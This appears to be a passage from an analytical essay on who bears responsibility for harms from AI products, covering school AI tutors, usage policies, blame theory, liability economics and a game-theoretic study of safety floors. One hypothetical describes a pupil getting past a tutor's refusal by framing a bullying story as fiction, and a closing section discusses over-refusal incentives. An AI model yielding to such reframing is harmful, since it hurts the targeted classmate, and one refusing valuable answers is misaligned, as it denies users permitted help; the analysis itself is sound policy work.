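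The company that deals with the school must ensure the product meets the standards, even when a company further up the supply chain has to do the work. This would be demanding for the twelve-person tutor firm, which cannot retrain the model. But the firm can at least run a few hundred long test conversations, switch developers if the results are bad, and spread the cost over all its customers.

Even with the English standards, no regulator has to approve an AI tutor before it goes on sale, and schools keep their own safeguarding duties, including for filtering and monitoring. A head teacher would still have to ask the firm for evidence and decide whether to believe it. But she can ask whether the product meets a published standard, which is much easier to answer than whether it is safe.

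In July 2025, the US Department of Education sent guidance on AI to school systems and other recipients of its grants. It explained how they could spend the money on AI and set out principles such as keeping educators in charge and protecting pupils' privacy. This kind of guidance suits decisions that differ between schools, like whether to allow AI in art lessons, but it is an inefficient way to establish facts about a product. If 400 districts each spend 20 hours reviewing the same AI tutor, that is 8,000 hours in total, and perhaps none of them has tested how it handles a long conversation.

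### Staff policy and the teacher who checks every answer

No company can decide for a school which uses of AI to allow. A school that is unsure about a product can simply block it. According to Sparks, New York City has imposed a one-year ban on pupils' use of AI tools in its elementary, middle and most high schools, and K-12 Dive reports that Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI tools for pupils in the same week. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's teachers' union, wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city lifts the ban.

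A more permissive policy takes more work because it has to specify which products staff may use, what pupil data they may enter and who approves exceptions. It also has to comply with local law. Law firm Shipman & Goodwin's note *Anthropic Launches Free Claude for Teachers AI Tool* points out that Connecticut has its own student privacy laws, so terms that follow FERPA may not be enough there.

Most policies and contracts make a teacher's review the final check on what the AI produces. This works well when she is preparing a lesson, because she knows the subject and can correct mistakes before anyone else sees them. With a live AI tutor, the pupil reads the answer first, and the teacher can only read the logs afterwards.

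Suppose she has 150 pupils, who each have three conversations with the tutor a week. At two minutes per conversation, reading them all would take her 15 hours a week. If software flagged 2% of them, she would have nine to read, which would take 18 minutes. But pupils' safety would then depend on how well the software chose those nine, and the school did not build the software. The vendor should therefore be responsible for alerts it fails to send, and the school for alerts that nobody reads.

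Careful review can also fail when the decision does not reach the person who needs it. In October 2025 an AI security camera at a school in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The district's safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and police handcuffed a sixteen-year-old. Although the camera's maker could have reduced false alarms, only the district could have fixed how its staff passed on review decisions.

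From December 2027, EU law will require human oversight when AI suggests marks that count towards a grade. A school that relies on this oversight should give teachers enough time to disagree with the suggested marks. A teacher with an hour to approve marks for 120 essays has 30 seconds for each, which is not enough to review them.

### What only a school can do

AI developers have a good argument for leaving some of the responsibility for safety to schools. A school decides how the AI is used, knows its pupils, and owed them a duty of care before it bought any software. A developer could not tell from a conversation that a pupil's weight had worried her form teacher for weeks, and most parents would object if the school sent that information to an AI company.

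People who speak for schools often agree that districts are responsible for student data. Phillips criticizes Anthropic, but he also calls districts "the legal stewards of student data" and wants them to decide before any teacher gets an account. *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year But I Have Questions*, from the educators' association TCEA, also holds districts responsible for protecting student information, and treats temporarily blocking a product as one reasonable response while they review it.

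The school that deployed the homework tutor failed at one of these tasks when it did not replace its absent log reviewer. Finding a colleague to read the logs would have taken a few hours of staff time, and neither company could have done it. The school knows its pupils, which is a strong reason to make it responsible for supervising them. But knowing a child well does not help anyone test software, so this does not justify making the school vouch for a model's accuracy.

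### When schools try to recover their costs

A school may also have to spend money because of a product's effects, for example by hiring another counsellor. School districts have tried to recover such costs from social media companies, with mixed results.

A California appeals court has declined to revive claims by four school districts, in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington, against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, the court agreed with the trial judge that the districts could not sue over children's mental health for negligence or public nuisance (harm to the community at large).

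School districts suing social media companies alleged that the companies had built addictive platforms and promoted them to pupils, placing a heavy burden on schools (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2024). The districts had paid for mental health support, extra supervision and sleeves that block phone signals. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) explains that the economic loss rule was an obstacle to the negligence claims. The rule generally prevents a person from recovering purely financial losses in negligence unless they result from injury or property damage. The judge found only one item outside the rule, a sink that a Florida pupil had damaged.

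A federal court has been more receptive. In February 2026, a judge in Oakland refused to dismiss similar claims by Breathitt County, a small rural school district in Kentucky (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools*, 2026). The companies settled before the trial for $27 million (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*). That is a large sum for a district of this size and suggests that the companies took the risk of a jury verdict seriously. But the settlement covers only Breathitt County, the first of about 1,200 similar cases to reach this point (Fortune, 2026), and it leaves the legal question open.

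Unlike these districts, the school with the homework tutor has a contract with the firm that sold the product. It could claim the cost of a counsellor under that contract, up to any limit it sets, though a twelve-person firm may not be able to pay in full. The school has no contract with the model's developer, so in California it would probably have to sue the developer for negligence, and the economic loss rule could defeat that claim even if the model was at fault.

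## Whether it is fair to place the burden on users

A school that hires a counsellor after its homework tutor fails may have to bear the cost itself, even if the model was at fault. A pupil who opens an account with a developer's own chatbot accepts responsibility for what it tells her. Both results may be lawful, but critics consider them unfair. Their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only to the extent that they could control what caused it and knew, or should have known, about the risk.
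2. Users and schools have little control over an AI model and know little about it.
3. Usage policies and terms of use blame them anyway.
4. These documents therefore put the blame in the wrong place.

### Blame and many hands

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias uses the example of a candle to explain the link between blame and control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. With more complicated machines, the operator learns what to expect from a manual, and she accepts responsibility for the results by using the machine as the manual describes.

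The test is harder to apply when many people contribute to a result. Political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials shape a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and how voluntary that contribution was. On this approach, the homework tutor's developer does not deserve all the blame just because it is the largest company involved. Blaming "the AI industry" would not help either, because nobody would then have to explain why the tutor had no alert for staff.

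Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in software in 1996, when teams were already building programs from parts that other people had written. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services complicate it further. When a firm builds on a model through an API, the supplier keeps the model, runs it and can change it.

### The responsibility gap

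If people deserve blame only for what they can control, critics who want to shift blame from users to developers might find that developers are excused too. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control to deserve blame.

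The gap is narrower for chatbots. Matthias's lift keeps learning while it works, whereas the model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test it thoroughly before release. A developer can also foresee a type of harm without predicting a particular reply. OpenAI may not know which of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users do. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* calculates that, with 900 million users, this would be 630,000 people a week.

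*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. It is less of a problem if the injured person is compensated anyway. Matthias points out that insurance and taxes already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Tracing intentions

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* tries to show that there is no gap in responsibility. It describes five layers of human choice in an AI system: the goal it learns to pursue, its training, its deployment, the user's prompts, and the monitoring and correction that follow. It argues that because people make deliberate choices at every layer, the connection to human intention may weaken but never disappears. A party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and what it could foresee. The paper compares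 a model to a die. Someone who makes a die that always lands on six has chosen the result, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the range of results but is still responsible for that choice.

The proposal is a good reply to a developer that says nobody can predict what its model will write, but it is less convincing about users. In most conversations the user has the most specific intention of anyone, which seems the right basis for blaming someone who demands a cruel story about a classmate. But a pupil who asks for the boiling point of ethanol also wants something specific, and she does not deserve blame for a wrong answer, because she could not foresee the error. Considering her intention adds little to that explanation.

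The paper also gives both operators and end users a duty of "vigilant ratification", which involves watching for failures and correcting them. A hospital with a safety team could do this, but a fifteen-year-old would have to notice problems that developers employ specialists to find.

A clear warning about a rare harm also probably does not shift responsibility from the designer to the user, because a user who knows that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous still does not know which one. The paper's author, Martin Hilbert, has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

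### What users control and know

Users have almost no influence over how safe a model is. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for handling emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. This is only one benchmark, and newer models have since replaced these, but such large differences suggest that this kind of safety depends heavily on developers' decisions.

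Business customers are not much better placed. Cobbe and colleagues observe that small firms typically get a take-it-or-leave-it contract and no access to the supplier's systems. They also depend on the supplier far more than it depends on any one of them.

Users control what they ask, whether they act on the reply and who else sees it. They also know what they want the answer for, which developers usually do not. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model and the setting where it is used to assess the risks reliably. Developers could learn more about how their models are used, for example by asking customers what a product is for or by monitoring how people use it.

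Users therefore mostly lack knowledge of the model's faults and control over them, but they often know and control what they use the model for. Schools also have more control than pupils, since a school can choose another product or switch the tutor off.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Usage policies impose duties and costs on users and give companies grounds for closing their accounts, but no contract can make a careful person blameworthy. Courts can also look past what a contract says. Cobbe and colleagues note that in data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to what a company does than to the role its contracts describe.

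A rule about who is responsible can affect whom people blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, while the technology continues to look faultless.

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the core. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had known for weeks about a clogging problem and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

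In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while the car drove itself. The driver may have been watching television. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

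Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent or that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

She writes about perceived blame rather than legal liability, but she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A user who has promised to check every answer might blame herself when a chatbot misleads her, and so not pursue a claim. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT could also influence public opinion, whether or not it succeeds in court.

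### The case for holding users responsible

Users make their own decisions, and blaming only companies for the results would treat adults as if they could not. A student who uses AI to write a cruel story about a classmate chooses the victim, writes the prompt and shares the result. If his school told him that the AI company was the real culprit, it would mislead him about his own responsibility. Excusing users could also encourage harm, because anyone planning a fraud could blame the company for not stopping him.

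General-purpose tools have more uses than their developers can list, and some requests are harmful only because of facts the developer cannot see. A request to "write a message that sounds like my sister" could be part of a birthday joke or a plan to steal her savings, and the developer often has only the user's word for which it is.

Users also benefit from AI, and it seems fair that people who gain from a risky activity should bear some of the burden. If developers were held responsible for every mistaken recipe, they might withdraw their free services, and people who cannot afford a human tutor would lose the most.

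These are good reasons to hold users responsible for their purposes and for what they do with an answer, but weaker reasons to hold them responsible for a model's faults. A candle maker loses control of a candle when it leaves the shop, but a developer that offers its model online still runs it and can refuse requests or replace the model overnight. Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that software companies demanded property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for what the programs did. Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services let suppliers keep control after deployment while disclaiming responsibility.

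In Matthias's account, the operator of a machine accepts responsibility for it because the manual describes how it will behave. A company that supplies a chatbot "as is" and does not promise accurate answers has not given its users a comparable description of how the chatbot will behave.

### Agreeing to terms that nobody reads

Companies can reply that users agreed to the terms, although hardly anyone reads them.

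Unread terms can still carry some moral weight. Someone who signs a climbing gym's form without reading it knows roughly what it says, that climbing is dangerous and she must follow the staff's instructions. She could have read it, so the gym can fairly hold her to the terms anyone would expect. But if a clause made her pay the gym's legal bills whenever an injured climber blamed her, her signature would count for much less. She had no reason to expect the clause, and the gym knew she had probably not seen it.

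AI companies' terms include some clauses that restate duties users already have and others that change what people owe each other. Users would expect a ban on harassment, and they had a duty not to harass people before they opened an account. Consent matters much more for clauses that change people's duties, such as a waiver of negligence claims or a promise to pay the company's legal costs. Users are unlikely to expect these clauses, so their consent to them is weakest.

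Consent requires a reasonable alternative. An adult who dislikes one chatbot's terms can try another, but will probably find similar terms there. A pupil whose teacher sets homework on an AI tutor has no choice about using it.

Placing the burden on users is fairer when they see a clear notice at the right moment. If a chatbot displays "This service often gets drug doses wrong. Ask a pharmacist" beside an answer about a dose, a user who ignores the notice has knowingly taken a risk. The company should still explain why its chatbot answers such questions at all.

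### Four cases

In each of these cases, changing one fact changes how much blame someone deserves.

Suppose a pupil doing homework on acids asks her school's AI tutor whether bleach cleans better with vinegar in it, and the tutor says yes. She tries it on the bathroom sink, and the chlorine gas puts her in hospital overnight. She deserves little or no blame, even though she could have read the label on the bottle. Her school gave her the tutor for learning chemistry, so she had no reason to doubt it, and she would hardly need it if she could reliably spot its mistakes.

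If her teacher had told the class that the tutor makes mistakes about household chemicals and that they must always check the label, the pupil would bear some responsibility, though less than an adult would.

A teacher has three hours one evening to approve AI-generated marks for 150 essays. Each essay is 600 words long, so at 250 words a minute she would need six hours just to read them. She approves all the marks. The AI has marked down pupils who write in a second language, and one of them misses a place in the advanced group.

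The teacher resembles Elish's operators because she is officially responsible for marks she had no time to check. Matthias pointed out the underlying problem, which is that nobody would need these machines if each one could have an expert to check it.

The teacher still deserves some blame, because by approving the marks she implied that she had checked them, and she could have told the head teacher that she had read only 20 essays. But whoever set the deadline deserves more. Reed and colleagues likewise expect organisations to prevent this kind of rubber-stamping through training and procedures. Cobbe and colleagues warned, when the AI Act was still a draft, that giving people duties they cannot fulfil may encourage them to pretend they have fulfilled them. If the teacher had been given two weeks and still approved the marks without reading the essays, she would have much less excuse.

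If the teacher corrects some of the marks, the school may conclude that the AI grader is accurate. An article on AIhub argues that Elish's account misses this kind of work, in which people near an AI system quietly prevent most of its failures and the system gets the credit.

Suppose a school receives an email from the firm that sells its AI tutor, warning that the current model often misses signs of distress after 40 messages. The firm advises schools to switch on a 40-message limit until it fixes the problem. The deputy head reads the email but leaves the limit off because pupils would complain. A week later, 60 messages into a conversation, the tutor praises a pupil for not eating. The school is clearly to blame, because it knew about this danger and could have prevented it in a minute.

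The school would have a much better excuse if the email had contained only the warning "AI can make mistakes", which is true but includes no guidance on what to do. A warning adds to the recipient's responsibility when it describes a particular failure and a practical way to avoid it.

A seventeen-year-old asks an AI tutor for a humiliating story about a classmate, and it refuses. He spends two hours rewording the request, eventually gets the story by pretending she is a character in a novel, and sends it to 40 people. He understands what he is doing, is in control of his actions and means to hurt her, so he would be to blame even if the tutor had no terms of use.

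Suppose instead that the tutor had written the story at the user's first request, because the developer had never tested how its model responds to bullying. The user would be just as blameworthy, since his purpose and the harm would be the same, but the developer would now be to blame as well.

### Why blaming the user does not clear the developer

The bullying case suggests that blaming the user more does not require blaming the developer less, although people often talk as if each harm came with a fixed amount of blame. If a technician leaves the school's chemistry store unlocked and a pupil steals acid from it, the pupil's guilt does not make the technician any less careless. When people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women without their consent, the users' guilt did not settle whether Grok's developer had taken reasonable care.

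Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed total to be divided. If a court sets them at €100,000, every euro the user pays is one the developer does not have to pay. The question in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* of what proportional share each party should bear is therefore a sensible one for damages. Dividing blame this way would be odd, because a careless developer would become less blameworthy if it sold its product to a careless school, simply because the school was also at fault.

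A developer may deserve no blame for what a determined user does. For example, it may have tested its model for bullying, trained the model to refuse and monitored for repeated attempts, but the user still got around these precautions. The developer is then blameless because of the precautions it took, and it would be equally blameless if the user had got around them by accident.

The critics' conclusion is therefore too broad. It is fair for a usage policy to hold a malicious user responsible, or to expect a school to act on a specific warning. It becomes unfair when the same contract also excuses the developer for faults that only the developer could have found or fixed. Many terms make users "solely responsible" for what a chatbot produces, which is usually a mistake because the developer shares some of the responsibility.

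## How the allocation changes what developers spend on safety

Liability rules also affect how much harm happens, because a developer that expects to pay for its model's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. A contract that makes someone else pay may remove that reason. Economists have studied this effect since the 1960s, usually with examples such as car accidents and dog bites.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

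Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first analytical study of how liability rules change behaviour. The goal of most work in this tradition is to minimise the sum of spending on precautions and expected losses from accidents. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' entry *liability for accidents* (2008) writes this sum as *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm an accident causes.

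Minimizing the total cost of care and accidents usually means accepting some accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses from 15 to 10. High care costs another 3 but lowers expected losses only from 10 to 8, so moderate care is best.

An obvious way to minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) argued in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that a court only has to decide which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court does not need to work out the right precautions itself.

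Assigning responsibility to the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost works best when one party's precaution makes the other's pointless. If an injurer could eliminate a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim could do it by spending 20, only the injurer should act. Shavell warns that this case can be misleading, because in most accidents both sides can help reduce the risk. Drivers can slow down and cyclists can use lights, so the law should give each of them a reason to be careful.

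### A fault in the homework tutor

Suppose a million pupils use homework tutors built on the same model. Each has a 1% chance per year of following a faulty computing instruction that wipes her laptop, which costs $500 to put right. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1% × $500, or $5 million. These figures are invented, and three precautions are available:

- The developer can spend $2 million on retraining the model, which cuts each pupil's chance of a loss to 0.2%.
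- The schools can spend $100,000 between them on a filter that catches a quarter of the faulty instructions that remain.
- Each pupil can check instructions against another source, which takes $6 worth of her time and halves her risk.

| Who acts | Precautions ($m) | Expected losses ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Schools | 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| Developer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
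| Developer and schools | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| Pupils | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Everyone | 8.1 | 0.375 | 8.475 |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the schools act. The schools' filter is by far the cheapest precaution, but a rule that relied on the schools alone would leave the total $1 million higher.

Checking by pupils costs more than it saves. Many chatbots' terms tell users to check every answer, but if all the pupils did so, the total cost would be higher than if nobody did anything. A cheaper check would help only a little. Checking at $2 per pupil would be worthwhile if nobody else acted, but not once the developer had retrained the model, because it would then save each pupil only 50 cents.

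The answer is different for a pupil with more to lose. Once the developer and the schools have acted, her chance of a loss is 0.15%, and checking halves it. Checking costs $6, so it makes sense if she would lose more than $8,000, perhaps because the laptop also holds the accounts of her parents' business.

Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on the number of users. It costs $2 million however many pupils benefit and saves each of them $4 on average, so it pays for itself only if more than 500,000 pupils use the model. This favours central repairs for faults that affect everyone. If a fault affected only 20,000 pupils taking one exam, retraining would save $80,000, and a filter in that one product would probably be better.

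### What liability leads the developer to do

If the developer owes nothing for wiped laptops and its customers cannot tell how risky its model is, it will probably not retrain the model, because retraining would cost $2 million and bring it no benefit.

Under strict liability, the developer retrains because retraining costs $2 million and saves it $4 million. Under a negligence rule, the result depends on what counts as negligent. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. By that test, the developer must retrain, but a pupil is not negligent for skipping a check that costs $6 and prevents an expected loss of $2.50.

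Negligence and strict liability therefore both lead the developer to retrain the model, provided the court can work out what the developer should have done. Shavell points out that courts overlook some kinds of care because those kinds are hard to observe. A court can establish how fast a driver was going but not how often she usually looks in her mirror. Likewise, a court could find out whether a developer ran a standard safety test but would struggle to judge how thoughtfully its staff chose the training examples. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do both well.

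Strict liability on the developer would give schools no financial reason to install the filter, because the developer would pay for every laptop anyway. The total would stay at $3 million. The developer could solve this by spending $100,000 on the filter, which would save it $250,000. The law could also make a school pay if it skipped a filter it should have had. Shavell shows that a similar rule for victims, called contributory negligence, gives both sides a reason to take the right amount of care.

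Contracts can undo these incentives. Suppose the law makes the developer liable, but 500 tutoring firms with 2,000 pupils each have promised to indemnify it. If they can all pay, the developer again bears none of the loss. Retraining would save the firms $4 million between them, but only $8,000 each, so no single firm would fund it.

If the firms cannot pay what they promised, the developer bears the rest and still has some reason to retrain.

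### When users can see the risk

It hardly matters who is liable when competition keeps prices down to costs and families know exactly how risky each model is. This example assumes that running the model costs $10 per pupil per year and, for simplicity, leaves out the schools' filter.

If developers are not liable, a family adds the expected loss to the price of a model. A model that has not been retrained then costs the family $15 ($10 plus an expected loss of $5), while a retrained one costs $13 ($12 plus an expected loss of $1). Families choose the retrained model, so a developer that skips retraining loses its customers.

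If developers are liable, an unimproved model costs $15 and a retrained one $13, because the price now includes the damages the developer expects to pay. Families again choose the retrained model. A disclaimer would only move $1 from the price to the family's own risk. Shavell reaches this result with water heaters. If buyers know how likely each make is to burst, manufacturers take the right amount of care even without liability.

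The result gives developers a serious argument for freedom of contract. If a business customer understands a model's faults and accepts the risk in return for a lower fee, the law may have no reason to interfere. A bank that has tested a model for six months may come close to meeting these conditions, but a fifteen-year-old with a chemistry question does not.

### Why customers may not pay for safety

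When families cannot tell which models are safe, they buy a $10 product over a $12 one. Knowing that tutors in general wipe 1% of laptops does not help them unless they can tell one developer's model from another's. Shavell explains that no firm will pay for a safer product if customers cannot recognise and reward it, so liability becomes necessary. He assumes that buyers' knowledge of cars, drugs and machines is limited in important ways, and the same is true of AI models.

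Better information is an alternative to liability. If an independent body published each model's rate of faulty instructions, schools could compare models before buying. This would work only for faults that somebody had thought to test for.

Market power can also keep developers from making worthwhile repairs. A school that has built a year of lessons around one tutor may stay even after learning about the fault, so the developer loses few sales by leaving it unrepaired. But even a monopolist would gain by spending $2 per pupil on a safer tutor if every family would pay $4 more for it.

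The difficulty arises when customers differ. Suppose 900,000 families would lose $500 if a laptop failed and would buy the tutor at almost any price. The other 100,000 would lose only $50 and are close to giving it up. To keep all the families at a single price, the monopolist can charge only 40 cents more for the retrained model, because the hesitant families would gain only that much from it. This brings in $400,000, so the monopolist does not retrain, although doing so would save the other families $3.6 million.

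Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. Suppose a firm with $50,000 supplies AI tutors that sometimes wipe families' laptops, and the law makes it alone liable. It can never lose more than $50,000, however many laptops are wiped, so it has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a filter that would save families $1.25 million. Families would look elsewhere if they knew this, but not if they assumed the firm would compensate them. Insurance can help if insurers charge careless firms more, but insurers also have to find out which firms are careless.

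Even where customers know little, liability may not be worth its cost. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky concluded in 2010 that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products (Hylton, 2013). Lawyers and courts are expensive, and regulation or a company's fear for its reputation may already keep a product reasonably safe. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in "The Easy Case for Products Liability Law".

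### A game between a developer and a specialist

A developer finishes its model before an integrator adapts it, so the developer can plan around what the integrator will have to do later. The homework example leaves this out because it treats each party's decision about precautions as separate. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) studies this interaction using a mathematical model of two companies, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for one use.

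In the game, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. The developer then chooses how much performance and safety to build in. The specialist can add more of either but cannot remove any. Finally, the product earns revenue that depends on its performance and safety, and the companies share it in a fixed proportion. If either company stays out, neither earns anything.

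Each company pays for its own contribution and tries to maximize its profit. Laufer and colleagues solve a version in which costs rise with the square of the contribution, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. They work backwards, first finding the specialist's best reply to any model it might receive, then the developer's best choice given that reply.

A safety floor that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must meet the floor to sell anything, so it can contribute less to safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an account of Laufer's research, compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on large suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

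This "backfiring" happens only when the rule is weak, meaning the floor is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it. It can happen when the regulator sets floors for both companies, but never when it sets one for the developer alone.

Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for games with these costs. First, if both companies would profit from investing in performance and safety without regulation, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire. This holds whether work on safety makes performance cheaper to improve or somewhat more expensive. Second, under slightly narrower conditions, floors a little above what each company would choose on its own raise safety and make both companies more profitable.

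They also solved one version of the game on a computer for 105,651 combinations of floors. Some combinations lowered safety, and others left both companies better off. In another 49,686 simulated games, the companies negotiated their revenue shares after learning the rules. Some rules still lowered safety, but only within a narrow range and by a modest amount, and more of the rules helped both companies.

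Each simulation applies the same equations to a different pair of floors, and none uses data from an AI company, so the large number of simulations is not evidence of how often real rules backfire. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as proof that these effects can arise, and caution against reading them as policy prescriptions.

### The game in numbers

A simplified version shows how the developer's calculation works. It is an illustration and does not describe any real company or law. It leaves out performance, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an earlier version of the paper, do in one section. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, *s*, and the companies split it equally. The developer adds *d* and the specialist adds *a*, so *s = d + a*, and each pays the square of its own contribution:

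Developer's profit = *s*/2 − *d*²

Specialist's profit = *s*/2 − *a*²

| Safety floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.70 for the specialist | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.338 | 0 |
| 0.35 for the developer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
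| 0.35 for the developer, 0.70 for the specialist | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

Without rules, each company stops at a safety level of 0.25, because a little more safety would cost it more than the half of the extra revenue it keeps.

A floor of 0.45 for the specialist makes the product less safe than the 0.5 it would have reached without one. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.45. The developer then collects half the revenue, 0.225, at no cost, which is more than the 0.188 it earned before. The specialist makes almost nothing but still prefers that to leaving the market. Compared with before, it contributes 0.2 more and the developer contributes 0.25 less, so safety falls to 0.45. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

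A much stricter rule for the specialist does improve safety. With the rule set at 0.7, the specialist could not cover its costs alone, so the developer adds just enough to keep it in business and takes all the profit. The earlier version of the paper also observes that rules for specialists alone often let the developer squeeze their profits. A regulator that cared only about safety might accept this, although a specialist with no profit has little reason to enter the market.

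With minimum safety levels of 0.35 for the developer and 0.7 for the finished product, the developer and the deployer each add 0.35, bringing safety to 0.7. Both earn more than they would without rules.

The companies could not reliably reach this outcome through an informal promise. Once the developer had added 0.35, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.228 to 0.238 by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. The developer's profit would fall to 0.178, and since it can foresee this, it would not add 0.35. A regulator's floors solve the problem by preventing either company from going back on the agreement.

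### How far the game applies to AI companies

The game represents safety as a single number, and a unit from the specialist counts the same as a unit from the developer. This is plausible for some precautions. If a rule required AI homework tutors to block most instructions that could wipe a laptop, a tutoring firm could add a filter, and the developer might then do less in training. But the firm could not retrain a model that misses signs of distress in long conversations. A strict minimum standard for noticing distress might instead lead the firm to switch developers, which would give developers a reason to do more.

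Laufer and colleagues mostly analyze one developer and one specialist, but they suggest that healthy competition between developers could reduce backfiring. A developer also serves many specialists. If only the tutoring firms faced a safety floor, the developer would be unlikely to weaken a model that hospitals and banks also use, unless it could offer the tutoring firms a separate version at little cost.

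Enforcement in the game is perfect, so both companies know the floor and neither sells a product that falls below it. A real tutoring firm might not notice that its product was below the floor, or might hope that the regulator wouldn't notice. The developer could then cut its spending without the firm making up the difference, and safety could fall further than it does in the game.

The game is also about minimum standards, so it does not directly cover liability. Under a liability rule, a company chooses how safe to be and then pays for the harm it causes. In the game, harm affects the companies only if it reduces their revenue. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether strict liability for developers would work better than a minimum safety standard.

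A usage policy is even further from what the game describes, because a regulator sets the game's floors and applies them to everybody, whereas a developer writes its own usage policy and decides when to enforce it. Developers may use these policies to push safety work onto their customers and do less themselves, but the game does not show that they do.

In the simplified version of the economic model, a developer that could set the specialist's minimum safety level and enforce it perfectly would choose 1.125, more than twice the unregulated level. The developer would contribute 0.375, make the specialist contribute the other 0.75, and take all the profit. It would want a strict standard because it would share the revenue from a safer product while the specialist paid for most of the safety. A real developer cannot see most of its customers' precautions, so a usage policy may shift legal risk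 to them without getting the safety work done.

The game is most useful as a warning about rules that regulate only the last company in the chain. Before adopting one, a legislature should ask whether the developer could respond by doing less safety work. The EU's AI Act reduces this danger by regulating developers as well, though some of their duties may be weak.

### What heavy liability for developers could cost

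Making developers pay for more harm would not always improve matters, because they might refuse too many requests (over-refusal). Suppose an answer about combining two medicines is worth $2 to the average user and causes an expected 20 cents of harm. Answering would be better overall. But if users pay a flat monthly fee and the developer earns only one cent from each answer, a developer that has to pay for all the harm loses an average of 19 cents by answering and may train the model to refuse.

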